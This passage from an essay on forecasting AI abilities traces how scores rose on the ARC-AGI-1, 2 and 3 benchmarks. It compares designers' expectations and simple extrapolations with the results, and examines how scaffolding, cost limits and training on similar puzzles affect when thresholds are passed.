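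The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will be a valuable test because it predicts when a new ability will appear. But even if it is correct, it should be compared with a baseline. Lifland and colleagues find that extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line also gives a date before the end of 2027. Their other simple extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. If the milestone arrives late in 2027, the team's forecast will have been no better than the straight line. If it arrives early in the year, as their more detailed model predicts, that would separately support the model.

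## The ARC-AGI tests, from near zero to nearly solved

The three ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles that people can solve but that AI models could not when each benchmark was released. The best models now score above 90% on all three. The many scores published in between show how early a forecaster could have predicted each rise.

### What the tests ask for

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems unlike any it has seen. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*).

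One puzzle from the second test shows coloured rectangles with holes, along with other shapes. The solver must colour each shape to match the rectangle with the same number of holes. Models had particular trouble with symbols like these rectangles, whose meaning exists only within the puzzle.

The first test was vulnerable to brute-force search through possible rules. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but the entries together solved 49%, mostly by this method. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, therefore uses puzzles that combine several rules or steps. At least two members of the public solved each task in its evaluation sets, so the puzzles are fair even though models failed them.

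ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no instructions and has to discover the goal. The Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, had ten people try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

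The score on the third test depends on how many actions the player needs:

Level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who finished the level, and a cap limits the credit for beating it. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15:

| Levels completed | Score with as many actions as people | Score with twice as many |
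|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 5 | 100% | 25% |

As with exact-match scoring in arithmetic, a model can make a lot of progress before its score rises much.

### How the scores rose

On the first test, the size of the jump depends on which systems one counts. Language models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, as Chollet recalls in a passage quoted by Willison (2024). Specialised systems were far ahead of them:

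| Date | Best language model | Best system of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0% (GPT-3) | 20% |
| Mid-2024 | 5% (GPT-4o) | 33% |
| Late 2024 | 32% (o1) | 55.5% |
| 20 December 2024 | 75.7% (o3 preview) | 75.7% (o3 preview) |

The o1 score comes from Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. A chart with only GPT-4o and o3 on it shows a leap of 71 points. Adding o1 splits the leap into steps of 27 and 44 points, and against the best system of any kind the gain was 20 points. That was still a large gain for about a month. (The competition systems ran on a different hidden set of tasks, so the comparison is approximate.)

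Scores on the second test rose steeply but in several steps over 18 months, from 3.0% for o3 in May 2025 to 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Chollet and colleagues treated scores below 5% as noise, so o3's score was no evidence of ability. ARC Prize (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December 2025. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Gains then slowed, with 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July and 95.0% for GPT-6 in September.

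Scores rose fastest on the third test, for which ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories instead of cutting them off.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
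| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard setup. Mowshowitz's review of the model, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives 79%.

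A widely shared comparison set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different setups. On the standard setup, the best score rose from 7.8% to 30.2% to 62.7% in eight weeks, which is still very fast. That sequence may also be missing an intermediate score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Fable models had scored around 20%, which would cut the step up to Opus 5's 30.2% from 22 points to about 10.

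*Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* shows that ARC Prize changed the instructions to models in its standard setup around the time it tested Opus 4.8. ARC Prize did not retest the earlier models, so some of the small rise from 0.5% to 1.5% may come from that change.

### What the tests' designers expected

The designers' statements before these rises are mostly too vague for the onset test. In December 2024, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's competition, called the unclaimed grand prize strong evidence that "the solution does not yet exist". Later that month, o3 scored 87.5%, more than the 85% needed to win, though at a cost far above the competition's limit. The statement described the present and gave no date, but a reader who took it as a forecast of no change would have been surprised within weeks.

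The designers were more accurate about what would cause progress. They had long argued that larger models alone would not solve the first test, and the training of language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024 with little effect on scores. The breakthrough came from models that reason at length before answering. A forecaster who accepted the designers' argument would have known what kind of change to watch for, but not when it would come.

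When o3's result came out, Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reported that early data suggested the model might score below 30% on the planned second test. The public version of o3, which differed from the one in the December trial, later scored 3%. This fits the prediction, but the prediction deserves little credit because the designers were building the test to be hard for such models. Someone can also predict that current models will do badly on a test without knowing when later ones will do well.

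For the third test, the designers did make a prediction about a future ability, and it was wrong. They expected that even when an AI solved a game, it might need many more actions than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Once leading models understand a game's rules, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. The designers also correctly expected significant progress in scaffolding during 2026.

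None of these statements attaches a probability to a score and a date, so we can't calculate a hit rate or Brier score for them, but simple baselines do allow a comparison.

### What simple forecasts would have predicted

The table below gives three forecasts at each date. The straight line and the S-curve each pass through an early score and the latest one. On the S-curve, the odds of success (the share right divided by the share wrong) grow by the same factor each month. The figures for the third test use the standard setup.

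| Test, forecast date and target date | No change | Straight line | S-curve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test, November to December 2024 | 55.5% | 60% | 60% | 75.7% |
| Second test, May to December 2025 | 3% | under 5% | under 5% | 37.6% |
| Second test, December 2025 to June 2026 | 37.6% | 69% | 90% | 89.2% |
| Third test, 1 June to 2 September 2026 | 1.5% | 3% | 6% | 62.7% |
| Third test, 9 July to 2 September 2026 | 7.8% | 12% | 27% | 62.7% |
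| Third test, 24 July to 2 September 2026 | 30.2% | 40% | 65% | 62.7% |
| Third test, 2 September to 9 November 2026 | 62.7% | 89% | 95% | 79% or 81.2% |

The third row shows how the S-curve works. On the second test, the odds rose from 0.03 to 0.60 between May and December 2025, about 19-fold in just under seven months. Another six months at that pace would multiply them by about 15, to 8.9, or a score of 90%. The starting score was within the range of noise, but a starting score of 1% would have raised the forecast only to 96%, and one of 5% would have lowered it only to 85%.

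With a threshold of 50%, none of these methods gave any warning while scores were flat. In May 2025 they all missed the coming rise on the second test, and in early June 2026 they all missed the one on the third. The S-curve worked after models had begun to score well, but on the third test it gave only 40 days' warning. It also predicted too much progress from September to November. Choosing the S-curve now, with the results known, also makes it look better, although Pimpale and colleagues had already used such curves to forecast in early 2025.

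In March 2026, a forecaster could have done better by using the earlier tests instead of the flat scores. The best systems took about five years to pass 50% on the first test. On the second, a commercial model passed 50% within 15 months of the test's release. Someone who expected the same pace on the third would have predicted that a system would pass 50% by June 2027. This happened in September 2026, nine months earlier, but extending the flat scores would not have predicted the rise at all. Two earlier tests, both made by the same designers, are very few for a base rate. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release a fourth test in early 2027, so forecasters could register such a prediction before any scores exist.

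### How the setup and the cost limit move the date

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that a model's score can depend heavily on the test setup. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older history, the same model scored 38.3%. This rise would have counted as an onset on a forecasting question with a 25% threshold.

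The gap was larger for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 96.7% with the provider adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% on the standard setup with maximum effort. The right setup depends on the question, since the standard one treats all companies' models alike and the adapter is closer to how people use the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's view that general settings open to every customer are fair but scaffolding designed for the benchmark is not.

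Purpose-built scaffolding moves the date further. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes Schema, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema scored 99% on the public games. Those games are easier than the hidden ones, so the result is not directly comparable with the official scores.

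| Threshold and conditions on ARC-AGI-3 | Date passed |
|---|---|
| 50%, purpose-built scaffolding, public games | by July 2026 |
| 50%, standard setup, hidden games | September 2026 |
| 90%, provider adapter, hidden games | September 2026 |
| 90%, standard setup, hidden games | not by early December 2026 |

"Human level" can also mean different scores. A score of 100% requires matching the human baseline on every game level, but many people never finish a game. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

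Cost limits can delay the onset of an ability by months. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. So o3 passed a threshold of 85% only if the forecasting question allowed unlimited spending. Earlier results had given little reason to expect that spending more would help. ARC Prize (2024) had noted that its public leaderboard showed about the same progress as the competition, even though the leaderboard allowed 1,000 times the computing budget.

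On the second test, a commercial model had passed 85% by June 2026, but competitors working offline on limited hardware first did so in that year's contest, whose results came out in December. The winning score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states a $10,000 limit for the systems it shows. A forecasting question with that limit would exclude every run of GPT-6 Astra on the third test, because those runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000. By December, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported that an open model running for nine hours on a single graphics card had scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

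### Whether a new score means a new ability

A model can have an ability before a benchmark shows it. In the ARC Prize Foundation's trials, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without scaffolding and 97.1% with scaffolding from researchers at Duke. The model could evidently play that game, given a suitable way of working. But it scored 0% on another game both with and without the scaffolding, so the scaffolding had not given it a general ability to learn new games.

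A high score can also reflect practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent ARC-style tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions, repeating this until it has covered most of the kinds of puzzle in the test. The Foundation believes something like this happened with the first two tests, intentionally or not. While solving one puzzle, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own numbering of colours, although its instructions mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC-AGI. This suggests that its training data contained many such puzzles, but does not show how much of its score depended on them.

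The designers therefore made the third test's hidden games unlike the public ones. Even so, developers could train on the general format once it was known, and Opus 5 was developed after that point. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning considered this consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game might be an isolated setback, and Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though smaller ones. Settling their disagreement about how far the ability extends would require results from many more unfamiliar games.

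The evidence for a real change is nevertheless strong. GPT-6 Astra solved hidden games with new rules, kept track of them in a compact notation of its own, and needed fewer moves than people. Training on similar games may have helped it, but it still had to work out the rules of each one. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and lack the complexity of the real world. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A forecaster who predicted the date of a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would have foreseen that models could learn small, closed games, but would need separate evidence to predict when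 they could do work like Epoch's.
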